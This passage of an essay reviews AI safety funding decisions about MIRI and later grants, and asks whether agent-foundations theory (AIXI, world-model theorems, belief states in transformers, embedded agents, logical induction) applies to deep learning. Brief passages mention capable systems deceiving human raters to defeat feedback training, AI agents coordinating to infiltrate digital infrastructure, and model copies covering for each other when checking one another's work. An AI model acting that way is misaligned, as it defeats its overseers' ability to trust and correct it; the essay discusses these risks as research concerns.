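Dewey's numbers are separate judgments, and multiplying them doesn't give his final figure. If the 75% were the chance that another approach would make HRAD unnecessary, for instance, the 20% would fall to 5%, but his final figure was 10%. He gave no formula and described his arguments about the alternatives as loose. His estimates were as high as they were partly because he respected MIRI's researchers, who were far more optimistic. He thought it would be a mistake to give their view as little as a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

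His figure for HRAD's applicability was low mainly because he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal agent had helped anyone design a working AI system or fix a problem in one.

Dewey also counted HRAD's shortage of strong advocates among AI researchers as evidence against it. MIRI's work on decision theory had won few advocates in its field too, yet he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because a few philosophers who had examined it seriously thought so. He attributed its lack of advocates to social distance and poor communication. The same explanation might apply to HRAD, but Dewey knew of no comparable group of outside experts who had studied HRAD closely and been impressed by it. He also noted that AI researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI had publicized, including corrigibility, so MIRI's reputation could not fully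 explain HRAD's lack of support.

Dewey's final 10% did not determine how much to spend. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at the time to come from field-building, which meant increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD was poorly suited to this because so few machine learning researchers were interested in it. In its favor, probably nobody else would fund it if Open Philanthropy didn't, whereas AI researchers and other funders might take up more conventional safety work anyway. MIRI could also use more money immediately, while other technical grants usually required a lot of staff time from the funder.

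Dewey concluded that HRAD should receive enough support to keep producing evidence about whether it was useful and to give other researchers a chance to come across it. MIRI seemed to him about the right size for that, and he was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth.

### The approach Dewey preferred

Dewey's preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Interpretability played no part in the comparison. Dewey argued that if people endorsed each step of a system's reasoning, a very harmful decision could only result from a series of steps they had endorsed. Even a vague model of human judgment would be enough for the system to predict that people don't want to be killed, and it could correct many of its other mistakes by checking with people when it was unsure. The approach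 fit well with existing machine learning, so he would have been very surprised if it did not apply to early advanced AI.

Dewey was right that this kind of method would be usable. Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research that started in 2026, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main alignment technique in use today. This technique trains models on people's ratings of their outputs, which is less than Dewey had in mind, because raters may approve an answer without checking the reasoning that produced it. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy itself warned that sufficiently capable systems could defeat the technique by deceiving the people who rate them. The method's wide use is therefore only partial evidence that it makes HRAD unnecessary.

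Some readers at the time doubted that the comparison had been fair. One argued that Christiano's approach might look better only because it was newer, since critics had discussed MIRI's at least ten times as much in public and so had found more of its problems. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticize because he was already writing code for them, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same difficulties. The same reader pointed out that all four technical advisors either had a background in machine learning or favored approaches based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI when it received a grant from Open Philanthropy, and no HRAD researcher seemed to have had a similar role in assessing that grant.

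Christiano is a poor example of an advisor who didn't understand MIRI's point of view, since he had started out pursuing its approach and knew the work better than almost anyone outside the institute. But the complaint about the OpenAI grant is reasonable, because people who share a research background can agree for reasons they don't notice, and asking a theorist for an opinion would have taken little effort.

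### Why the 2017 grant was larger

Later that year Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI from $500,000 to $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The researcher had an outstanding reputation in the field, was rated just as highly by at least one of the funder's close advisors, and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

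The funder was still skeptical after weighing its advisors' opinions. But it now had much stronger reasons to think that MIRI's research had some real chance of turning out to be extremely valuable, particularly because the research was so different from everything else in AI safety. The funder had also made more AI safety grants in the meantime, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

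That reasoning makes sense for a funder that expects most of its grants to fail and a few to succeed enormously. An advisor who thinks a line of research will probably lead nowhere and a reviewer who thinks it might be a breakthrough can both be right, and for this kind of grant the reviewer's opinion can matter more. Still, it is uncomfortable that one additional review contributed so much to a more than sevenfold increase in funding. MIRI might have received much less for the same work if the reviewer had been too busy to read the paper.

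The increase surprised some outsiders. A critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable than the 2016 one. He lost, and the money went to MIRI.

### What did the funder want in 2025?

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was choosing among many researchers it didn't know. Its call for technical proposals listed 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy marked some areas as favorites and warned applicants that it would hold others to a high bar.

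| Group | Areas | Favorites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehavior in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Model transparency, which is mostly interpretability, had the most research areas but only one of Open Philanthropy's eight favorites. The funder was keenest on adversarial work, in which one team tries to make an AI system safe and another looks for ways to make it misbehave. The number of areas in a group is therefore a poor guide to the funder's enthusiasm, and it doesn't show how much money the group would get. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew, and did not present it as a list of the most important research.

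Within model transparency, the funder most favored using interpretability for practical tasks, such as steering a model's behavior or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Applicants had to compare their methods with the best methods that did not look inside the model. The funder's stated reason was that interpretability had so far had few real-world applications and had seldom outperformed simpler methods. So the funder did not take the value of interpretability for granted either, but it could ask for a test of whether a project had succeeded.

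Open Philanthropy's guide to its research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), placed research on agency in an area called conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI. Most of that area concerned essays about how AI might develop, how it might become dangerous and whether existing research agendas would help, but the funder said it might also support foundational research into agency and intelligence. It suggested questions close to MIRI's old ones, such as how to identify an agent, which superintelligent minds would remain stable when they reflected on themselves, and whether an AI system's goals are represented separately from its beliefs. Applicants needed a strong record of progress on difficult philosophical problems, and the funder preferred projects with some connection to experiments, such as testing a method for identifying agents in a simulated environment where something like agency emerges.

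Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the high bar. The topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", meaning the progress that more money or effort could be expected to produce. The funder also thought it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It advised anyone who was also considering another research area to choose that one instead.

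The funder gave the same warning, in almost the same words, about research on more transparent architectures, an area of interpretability. This research tries to design language models that are easier to understand from the start, instead of explaining existing ones afterward. Such projects involve building and training models, so the funder can't have been objecting simply to theory. In both areas, a proposal can sound very attractive long before anyone can tell whether it will work. The funder wanted applicants working on architectures to eventually build a model as capable as a small existing one and check whether it was easier to interpret, but it named no equivalent test for agency.

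The funder also set a high bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It cited a lack of clear progress, especially in making such approaches efficient enough to compete with ordinary language models, and again cited its own lack of expertise. It was willing to pay applicants for three or six months of planning before deciding whether to fund a full project.

However, one of Open Philanthropy's favorite topics was theoretical. It especially wanted people with strong theoretical backgrounds to work on estimating the probability of rare misbehavior, a central problem for the Alignment Research Center. Researchers can check a method for doing this on a behavior that is uncommon but still frequent enough to count by running the model many times. They calculate the behavior's probability from the model's internal structure and compare it with the observed frequency. If the two are close,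 they have some reason to trust the method on behaviors too rare to count. There is no agreed answer to compare with a theory of what makes something an agent.

The remaining theoretical area was the study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to produce one kind of network rather than another when both would fit the data. The funder neither favored this area nor set a high bar for it. It wrote that experiments are usually better than mathematics for answering questions about today's models, but that they can't answer some questions, such as whether any of a vast number of possible inputs would cause a disaster. It expected theory to become more important as models grow more capable and people have more reason to distrust their outputs. Eligible work still had to avoid unrealistic assumptions and check its claims on real networks.

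This condition would exclude much of MIRI's early research, which deliberately assumed unlimited computing power. It also explains how Open Philanthropy could ask for theory while discouraging research on agency. In the same call, it wrote that most current safety techniques might fail on AI systems far beyond human ability, and that trusting such systems seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of their behavior. Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar argument in 2014, but they wanted the theory to start from ideal agents, while Open Philanthropy wanted it to start from trained networks.

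### Should a funder support research it cannot assess?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy argued that it should give MIRI some funding because its own judgment was uncertain. In 2025 it argued that a similar uncertainty should make it reluctant to fund research on agency. Both positions can be sensible. MIRI was a single organization that the funder had dealt with for years and could examine at length. An open call attracts applications from strangers, and any area with a reputation for low standards will attract more of them.

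Suppose that one theory proposal in ten is good and grantmakers can only pick at random, while half of the interpretability proposals they pick succeed. If all grants cost the same, one success takes an average of ten theory grants or two interpretability grants, so theory is the better use of money only if a successful theory project is worth more than five times as much as a successful interpretability project. This could be true of a result that made superintelligence safe, so an inability to judge proposals is not a sufficient reason to fund none of them. But grantmakers don't pick at random. If a topic's intellectual appeal exceeds its tractability, as Open Philanthropy believed, they may well prefer the most appealing proposals to those most likely to succeed, and do worse than chance.

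A funder that gives a field less because it doesn't understand the work also tends to stay ignorant of it, because a field with little money trains few experts for the funder to consult or hire. On MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page, which advertises fellowships with the funder's technical AI safety team, both program officers list interpretability among their areas, and one of them used to do research on it. The team is therefore well equipped to notice a weak interpretability proposal, but it would probably need outside help to judge work on decision theory or logical uncertainty.

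The 2016 review was an attempt to get such help, and it shows how much depends on the choice of judges. People who have not followed a field can check its proofs but may not see their purpose, while those who understand its aims often work in it or hope to. In 2017, a commenter listed researchers outside MIRI who could have reviewed its work, but three of them had joined MIRI since the grant. A funder could reduce this problem by asking theorists from neighboring subjects to spend weeks with the material, as Dewey did, and to explain the work back to the researchers before giving an opinion. Soares thought he had wasted a lot of time by not asking Dewey for such an explanation earlier.

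A funder can also choose people and let them choose the projects. In its 2025 call, the funder partly did this for the least familiar areas by asking for a strong record of progress in difficult fields with little feedback. It has since moved further toward this approach. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it closed a call for proposals so that its staff could look for people to fill gaps in the field, which takes more staff time per dollar spent. Coefficient Giving's 2026 list of ideas for new organizations, *Build something important*, requires only that a grantmaker who has thought about a problem wants to fund a solution.

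In its 2026 statement of priorities, Coefficient Giving emphasized larger grants, faster decisions and founders who could start ambitious organizations. It did not rank research areas. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder says staff time is the main limit on what it can do, which is also a reason to make a few very large grants to organizations that will choose their own research.

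The largest of these grants went to Resolution, a group that does theory and brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the nonprofit Timaeus. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July, a month after the organization started. The grant is almost eleven times the total of Open Philanthropy's four main grants to MIRI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks it down into $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organization needs. A small part is for grants to other alignment researchers, so Coefficient Giving has also delegated some of its funding decisions to people who know theory better than its own staff do.

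That grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had used eight outside reviewers and about 100 hours of Dewey's time to decide on a grant 1/320 the size, although that review was meant to inform later decisions too. The founders of Resolution also had track records that a funder could evaluate without deciding whether their theories were correct. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured position in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

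Resolution plans to test theory against experiments and to look for guarantees about how trained systems behave. It lists agent foundations as one of its many interests, and expects some of the ideas to be useful when researchers apply them to existing language models. Open Philanthropy asked for roughly this kind of theory in 2025, on a far smaller scale. The grant therefore doesn't mean that the funder now favors MIRI's original program. Someone who wants to study idealized agents for their own sake would still have to persuade Resolution's directors or another funder.

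Coefficient Giving relied on reputation even more clearly when it gave the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after first talking to him. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence that someone can solve hard mathematical problems, but weaker evidence that they will recognize which problems matter for alignment. Reviewers had struggled to assess this part of MIRI's work in 2016. Resolution's founders similarly write that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions.

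Tsimerman's institute also plans to publish without academic peer review, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. That will save time, which matters if advanced AI is close, but Coefficient Giving will have fewer independent opinions when it decides whether to renew the grant.

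## Does a theory of ideal agents apply to systems made by deep learning?

Some theory about ideal reasoners describes trained neural networks, but the theory researchers have confirmed so far is mostly about prediction, and little of it comes from MIRI's own agenda. One of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for skepticism in 2016 and 2017 was doubt that MIRI's research would apply to deep learning.

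The objection is that the theory may not describe neural networks, because engineers don't design them from axioms. Agent foundations researchers state the properties that good reasoning should have as axioms, then work out what kind of reasoner satisfies them. Engineers choose an architecture and a measure of success, and training adjusts billions of weights until the outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the network should reason, and training doesn't guarantee that it will satisfy the axioms. Even if the theory describes the network roughly correctly, it may not help anyone improve it. For example, a programmer who knows that a chess program approximates perfect play still doesn't know which positions it gets wrong.

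### AIXI

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is a good test of the objection because it is an unusually complete description of one. It combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner. At each step *t* the agent takes an action *a*(*t*) and receives a percept *e*(*t*), which consists of an observation and a reward *r*(*t*). It considers every program that could be producing its percepts in response to its actions, and drops those that disagree with what has happened so far. It then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward up to some final step *m*, assuming that it will also choose as well as possible later. In slightly simplified notation from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the rule is:

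next action = argmax<sub>*a*(*t*)</sub> Σ<sub>*e*(*t*)</sub> … max<sub>*a*(*m*)</sub> Σ<sub>*e*(*m*)</sub> [*r*(*t*) + … + *r*(*m*)] · Σ<sub>*p*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>

The last sum is over every program *p* that turns the whole sequence of actions into the whole sequence of percepts, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. The other sums average over what might happen, and each "max" selects the best action at a later step.

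Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history. Under a 10-bit program, the left button gives 1 point and the right button gives none. Under a 12-bit program, the right button gives 3 points and the left button gives none. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 80%. The left button is then worth 0.8 points on average and the right button 0.6, so AIXI presses the left button. If two steps remained, AIXI would also take into account that the first press reveals which program is correct.

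No computer can run AIXI, because some programs run forever without producing another percept and no general method can identify them all. It is possible to add up the weights of the programs that have produced the right output so far, but that total can only rise, and there is no way to tell how far it is from the true value. Even if the true value were known, planning would be infeasible, because with two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible futures over 50 steps.

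That alone doesn't explain AIXI's lack of practical influence. Nobody can search Shannon's full tree of chess moves either, but chess programs use the idea by searching part of the tree and estimating how good the positions at the end are. Dewey knew of no comparable use of AIXI. He granted that one could in theory describe a neural network that predicts its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but thought the two might be too different for the description to explain how the network works or fails. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker case for the theory than the one MIRI was making.

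AIXI's record is evidence that a full specification of an ideal agent won't serve as a design. It is weaker evidence against theory that supplies concepts or establishes what properties any capable system must have.

### Altair's defense of theory without experiments

Theorists have sometimes found the right concepts long before engineers could use them. Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, when no general-purpose electronic computer existed. Shannon's measure of information applies to any communication channel, whatever it is made of. Bayes's rule for updating beliefs dates from the 18th century, and researchers now use it to work out what probabilities a language model should assign.

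Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the field to the early theory of computation and explains why outsiders often find it puzzling. Altair considers the field neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can prove theorems from axioms that reflect nothing real, while scientists look for theories that explain their observations and then test them on new ones. Altair wants to understand agents, which exist in the real world, but does so by reading mathematics books, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that the next step was an experiment.

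One reason is that the powerful agents Altair wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Altair also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better, much as axioms can be enough to settle a conjecture that nobody has proved yet. There are precedents in computing. People deliberately invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built machines that could run them, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they built quantum computers.

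In a long comment on *Agent foundations*, an anonymous reader disputed most of this. The reader argued that people remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. The reader also said that theorists could already test their ideas on humans and existing AI models, since both behave like agents in some respects. If a theory doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to trust what it implies about the first dangerous systems. Another commenter replied that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many of science's basic concepts, including Turing machines and information theory, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. The first reader answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them.

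The critic is right that theorists need a way to tell when they have chosen the wrong concept, but it doesn't have to be an experiment. In the 1930s several mathematicians defined computation in different ways and the definitions turned out to be equivalent, which was strong evidence that they had found the right concept. Agent foundations has no similar agreement between definitions, and Altair concedes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

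Altair's claim that existing models don't display the phenomenon has also become harder to defend since August 2025. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from that year in which AI agents coordinated to infiltrate digital infrastructure. When another reader compared the field to string theory, Altair replied that the aim was a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the reader asked to see some of those predictions. Other researchers have made such predictions, though mostly without using agent foundations.

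### What must a capable agent have learned?

Neural networks could satisfy axioms about ideal agents even if no engineer designs them to. If only systems with a certain structure can do a task well, then any training that produces a system good at the task must also produce that structure. One advantage of this reply to the objection is that researchers can try to prove it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a version of it in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume only that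 for every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, without assuming that it plans, has beliefs or satisfies any axiom of rationality.

They then show how to work out the world's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot succeeds in opening a stiff door 30% of the time. Someone lets it choose between two goals for 100 attempts: succeed at most *r* times, or succeed more than *r* times. Its first action shows which goal it is pursuing. When *r* is 10, a competent robot chooses the second goal, and when *r* is 50 it chooses the first. It switches when *r* is around 30, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of how the world responds.

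If *P* is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 30% and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points if the agent is perfect, and 9.2 points if it succeeds only half as often as it could. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its world if it can pursue long sequences of subgoals. But Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even when the agent is optimal.

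They also tried the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, and it fell with depth at about the rate in the formula.

The theorem holds for any architecture and training method, so it applies to deep learning. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information needed to simulate its world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They also take the agent's goals as given, whereas alignment researchers mostly worry about goals they can't see.

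The result draws little on MIRI's work. It uses standard tools from reinforcement learning, and its authors work at an AI company. However, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended it. Cifuentes wrote the paper at Dovetail, Altair's agent foundations research group, with funding from ARIA. Dovetail's stated mission is to understand AI agents through foundational mathematics, according to a response to Altair's post, *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025).

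The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes proved that agents that do choose at random must also learn about their world, as long as their success rate is more than half the best possible. Below that, the proof fails because an agent could meet the requirement by tossing a coin between the two goals. Cifuentes also showed that far fewer goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences, and that the error then shrinks faster as depth increases.

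Another of Cifuentes's results covers agents that can't fully see the state of the world, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, and that moving at random is an optimal way to pursue them after the first step. The agent only has to judge at the start which of the two outcomes is more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities, and if speed mattered, the theorem might be false. The proof therefore requires only an ability to compare probabilities correctly, which is less than the term "world model" suggests.

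### Belief states in transformers

Prediction offers a more direct test, because researchers can calculate what an ideal predictor would believe and look for those beliefs inside a network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work, using computational mechanics, a theory originally developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

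One of their examples is a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. An observer who starts watching partway through doesn't know which of the three positions comes next, so each has probability 1/3. If the observer sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the observer then sees a 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next.

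This set of probabilities is a belief state, and Bayes's rule updates it after every symbol. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, and *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> contains the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from one hidden state to another or staying in the same one, the new belief state is η*T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> divided by the sum of its entries. The observer in the example expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability both before seeing anything and after seeing 1 and then 0, but the two belief states imply different things about later digits. Even a network trained to predict only the next digit should therefore represent them differently, because it will soon have to predict those later digits too.

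Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on the output of two such machines. For one machine, the set of all possible belief states forms a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states, and the same fractal appeared. It disappeared when they shuffled the belief states so that the inputs and belief states no longer matched. In the network trained on the other machine, the distances between the represented beliefs closely matched the distances between the true belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in the next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). This is good evidence that the network learned more than its training directly rewarded.

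The machines had only three to five hidden states, and the experiment showed that the beliefs were present in the network, but not that the network used them. The theory also doesn't explain why Shai and colleagues found the beliefs in a linear form, which makes them easy to read. Optimal prediction doesn't require that form, because someone had already built a transformer by hand that solved one of the tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

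Later studies have addressed some of these limits. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used six ordinary open models not trained for the task. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from one of 40 machines, 30 of them newly designed, and looked for that machine's belief states. Linear probes recovered them with a peak *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced a belief with a different one, the model's predictions usually changed to match, but inserting a random belief had no such effect.

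Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for others. In most cases, the models also predicted only about as accurately as a simple method that uses the last three to five symbols. Some of the information in the middle of the network apparently doesn't reach the output. Still, the theory has now passed a test on full-sized language models, and no one has shown as much for AIXI.

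Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got around this by adding a known hidden state. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching to a neighboring direction on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents alone. Its activations tracked the ideal beliefs about the current direction with an *R*² of 0.49, a much weaker fit than in the artificial cases. A comparison model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit came from recognizing the eight directions and only the remaining 0.08 from learning how they followed one another. The new model did arrange the eight directions in the correct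 order around a ring. That order fit better than any of the 2,519 alternatives, though the ring explained only 38% of the variation.

Two other studies cover cases where several things are hidden at once. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on independent hidden processes track each one in its own, nearly perpendicular set of directions, even when they have plenty of room to track them jointly. Ehrlich and colleagues extended this to agents that respond to each other. If each of two agents has three hidden states and one of them has three possible actions, tracking every combination takes 26 dimensions, while tracking the agents separately takes 10. Their transformer kept its beliefs about the two agents separate, and replacing its belief about one agent changed its predictions almost exactly as intended, though this intervention did not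 work for every pair of agents they tried.

The agents in this work are simple machines without goals that receive symbols, update a hidden state and emit other symbols. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any two interacting streams of symbols can be described as a pair of such agents, so finding these machines in a network isn't evidence that the network contains or recognizes agents in MIRI's sense.

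The belief-state studies have some connection to agent foundations, because Solomonoff's predictor also updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule. But it considers all programs, whereas these experiments use a small machine whose details the researchers know, so they can calculate the correct beliefs and check for them. Computational mechanics comes from physics, and none of this work requires MIRI's research on decision theory, logical uncertainty or corrigibility. The studies are best described as interpretability guided by theory. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project all supported the study by Balcells and colleagues, which fits the preference for theory about trained networks that Open Philanthropy stated in 2025.

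### Will theory outlast today's networks?

Defenders of theory also argue that interpretability tools may become obsolete when AI designs change. Researchers fit a probe or sparse autoencoder to a particular network, and Richens and colleagues point out that it may need retraining if the network's weights or environment change. They say their own method needs only the agent's choices and works for any architecture. Shai and colleagues also expected to find belief states in networks other than transformers, and cite a project that had already found them in recurrent networks.

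The advantage is real but smaller than it sounds. Balcells and colleagues used the same theory for models from three developers, but still had to fit new probes for every layer and every sequence of symbols. They used the theory to decide what to look for, and needed interpretability tools to find it. Fitting a linear probe also takes little work, so repeating it is a minor burden unless a new design makes the activations much harder to read.

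A theorem that holds for every capable agent, such as the one about world models, can't distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one. An operator who wants to know whether a particular model is hiding something needs facts about that model, which interpretability researchers at least try to provide.

Theory might become more useful as AI improves, since more capable systems may be closer to the ideal. The world-model theorem gives this some support, because its error bound shrinks as agents become more reliable and handle longer goals. But the theorem covers only what agents know about the world. Nobody has proved anything similar about whether agents' goals stay the same when they learn, or whether they accept correction.

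### Agents that are part of their world

Research on embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about, depends much more on agent foundations proper. AIXI is outside the world it reasons about, like someone playing a video game who sees the screen and presses buttons. People had long assumed that this would make it fail as a model of an embedded agent, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove how it would fail.

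Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant that uses one universal predictor for both its percepts and its own actions. They tested it in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where the reward is always a copy of the last action, 0 or 1. A person would soon notice the pattern, but they showed that for some sequences of actions the predictor never becomes permanently confident of it.

The universal predictor's probabilities don't add up to 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them so that they do partly fixes this failure, because the agent then learns any environment that involves no chance. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with chance, but they haven't settled the question. The failure also may not matter in practice. They assumed that an adversary chooses the actions, and an agent choosing its own actions might never produce a sequence that causes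 the failure.

AIXI can't correctly model a world that contains another AIXI, because it only considers programs that are easier to compute than itself. Wyeth and Hutter think a better solution to this problem came from MIRI, whose researchers proposed a reflective oracle in 2015. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program consults the same device. A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking what it will do and then doing the opposite, but the oracle can avoid this by answering at random. With such a device, AIXI can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how such an agent would handle improving itself.

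A team at Google has built on the same idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Hutter is a coauthor, and the team credits both MIRI's reflective oracles and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on embedded agency. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein had argued for cooperation in this case in 2014.

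Meulemans and colleagues suggest this as a model of current AI agents, because a language model also predicts its own actions and what it will observe. Different agents are also often copies of the same model. The comparison isn't exact because, as they point out, developers usually treat the predictive model only as a starting point, then train it by reinforcement to repeat actions that earned rewards, without using its predictions to plan.

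Researchers could test whether the theory describes such systems. They could have a language model play a prisoner's dilemma, sometimes against a copy of itself and sometimes against a different model, and vary what they tell it about its opponent. If it cooperated more when told it was facing a copy, that would fit the theory. But the model was probably trained on many discussions of this puzzle and might be repeating them, so the researchers would need unfamiliar games in which reasoning about similarity leads to a different choice. The answer would matter for safety because developers may ask copies of a model to check each other's work, and copies that can cooperate without communicating could also cover for each other.

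## Did interpretability's measurable results amount to progress on safety?

Interpretability has helped AI companies test their models for safety, but the scores that researchers worked hardest to improve in 2024 did a poor job of predicting which tools would help. Measurable results were part of the field's appeal, because a grantmaker who couldn't judge a theory of agency could still see whether one interpretability tool scored better than another. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked some applicants to compare their tools with simpler methods. Agent foundations also had milestones, but it was much harder to connect those milestones to safety.

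### Logical induction

The clearest of those milestones is logical induction, which concerns what a reasoner should believe about mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove or refute. A favorable review of this result helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support for MIRI in 2017. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner who thinks a statement is 75% likely must buy and sell its share at 75 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow process publishes more theorems.

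A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the day and the prices so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not. To define this formally, let *T*<sub>*i*</sub> be its trades on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives. Let *W* be any way of labeling statements true or false that ordinary logical rules allow, given the theorems published by day *n*. Then *W*(*T*<sub>1</sub> + … + *T*<sub>*n*</sub>) is what the trader's holdings would be worth on day *n* if *W* were correct. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every *n* and every such *W*, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

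The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the result, notes that this particular limit on computing time isn't crucial.

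Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day spends $4.50 before then, which is the most it could lose. From day 10 on, every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion must therefore raise its price toward $1.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose a theorem shows that at least one of two statements is true, although neither can be proved on its own, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10 together. To avoid losing money this way repeatedly, the reasoner has to keep its probabilities consistent with each other.

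The same argument applies to any pattern a fast program can find, because a trader could profit from the pattern until the reasoner learned it. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, for instance, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. It also comes to believe many theorems long before anyone proves them, and to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

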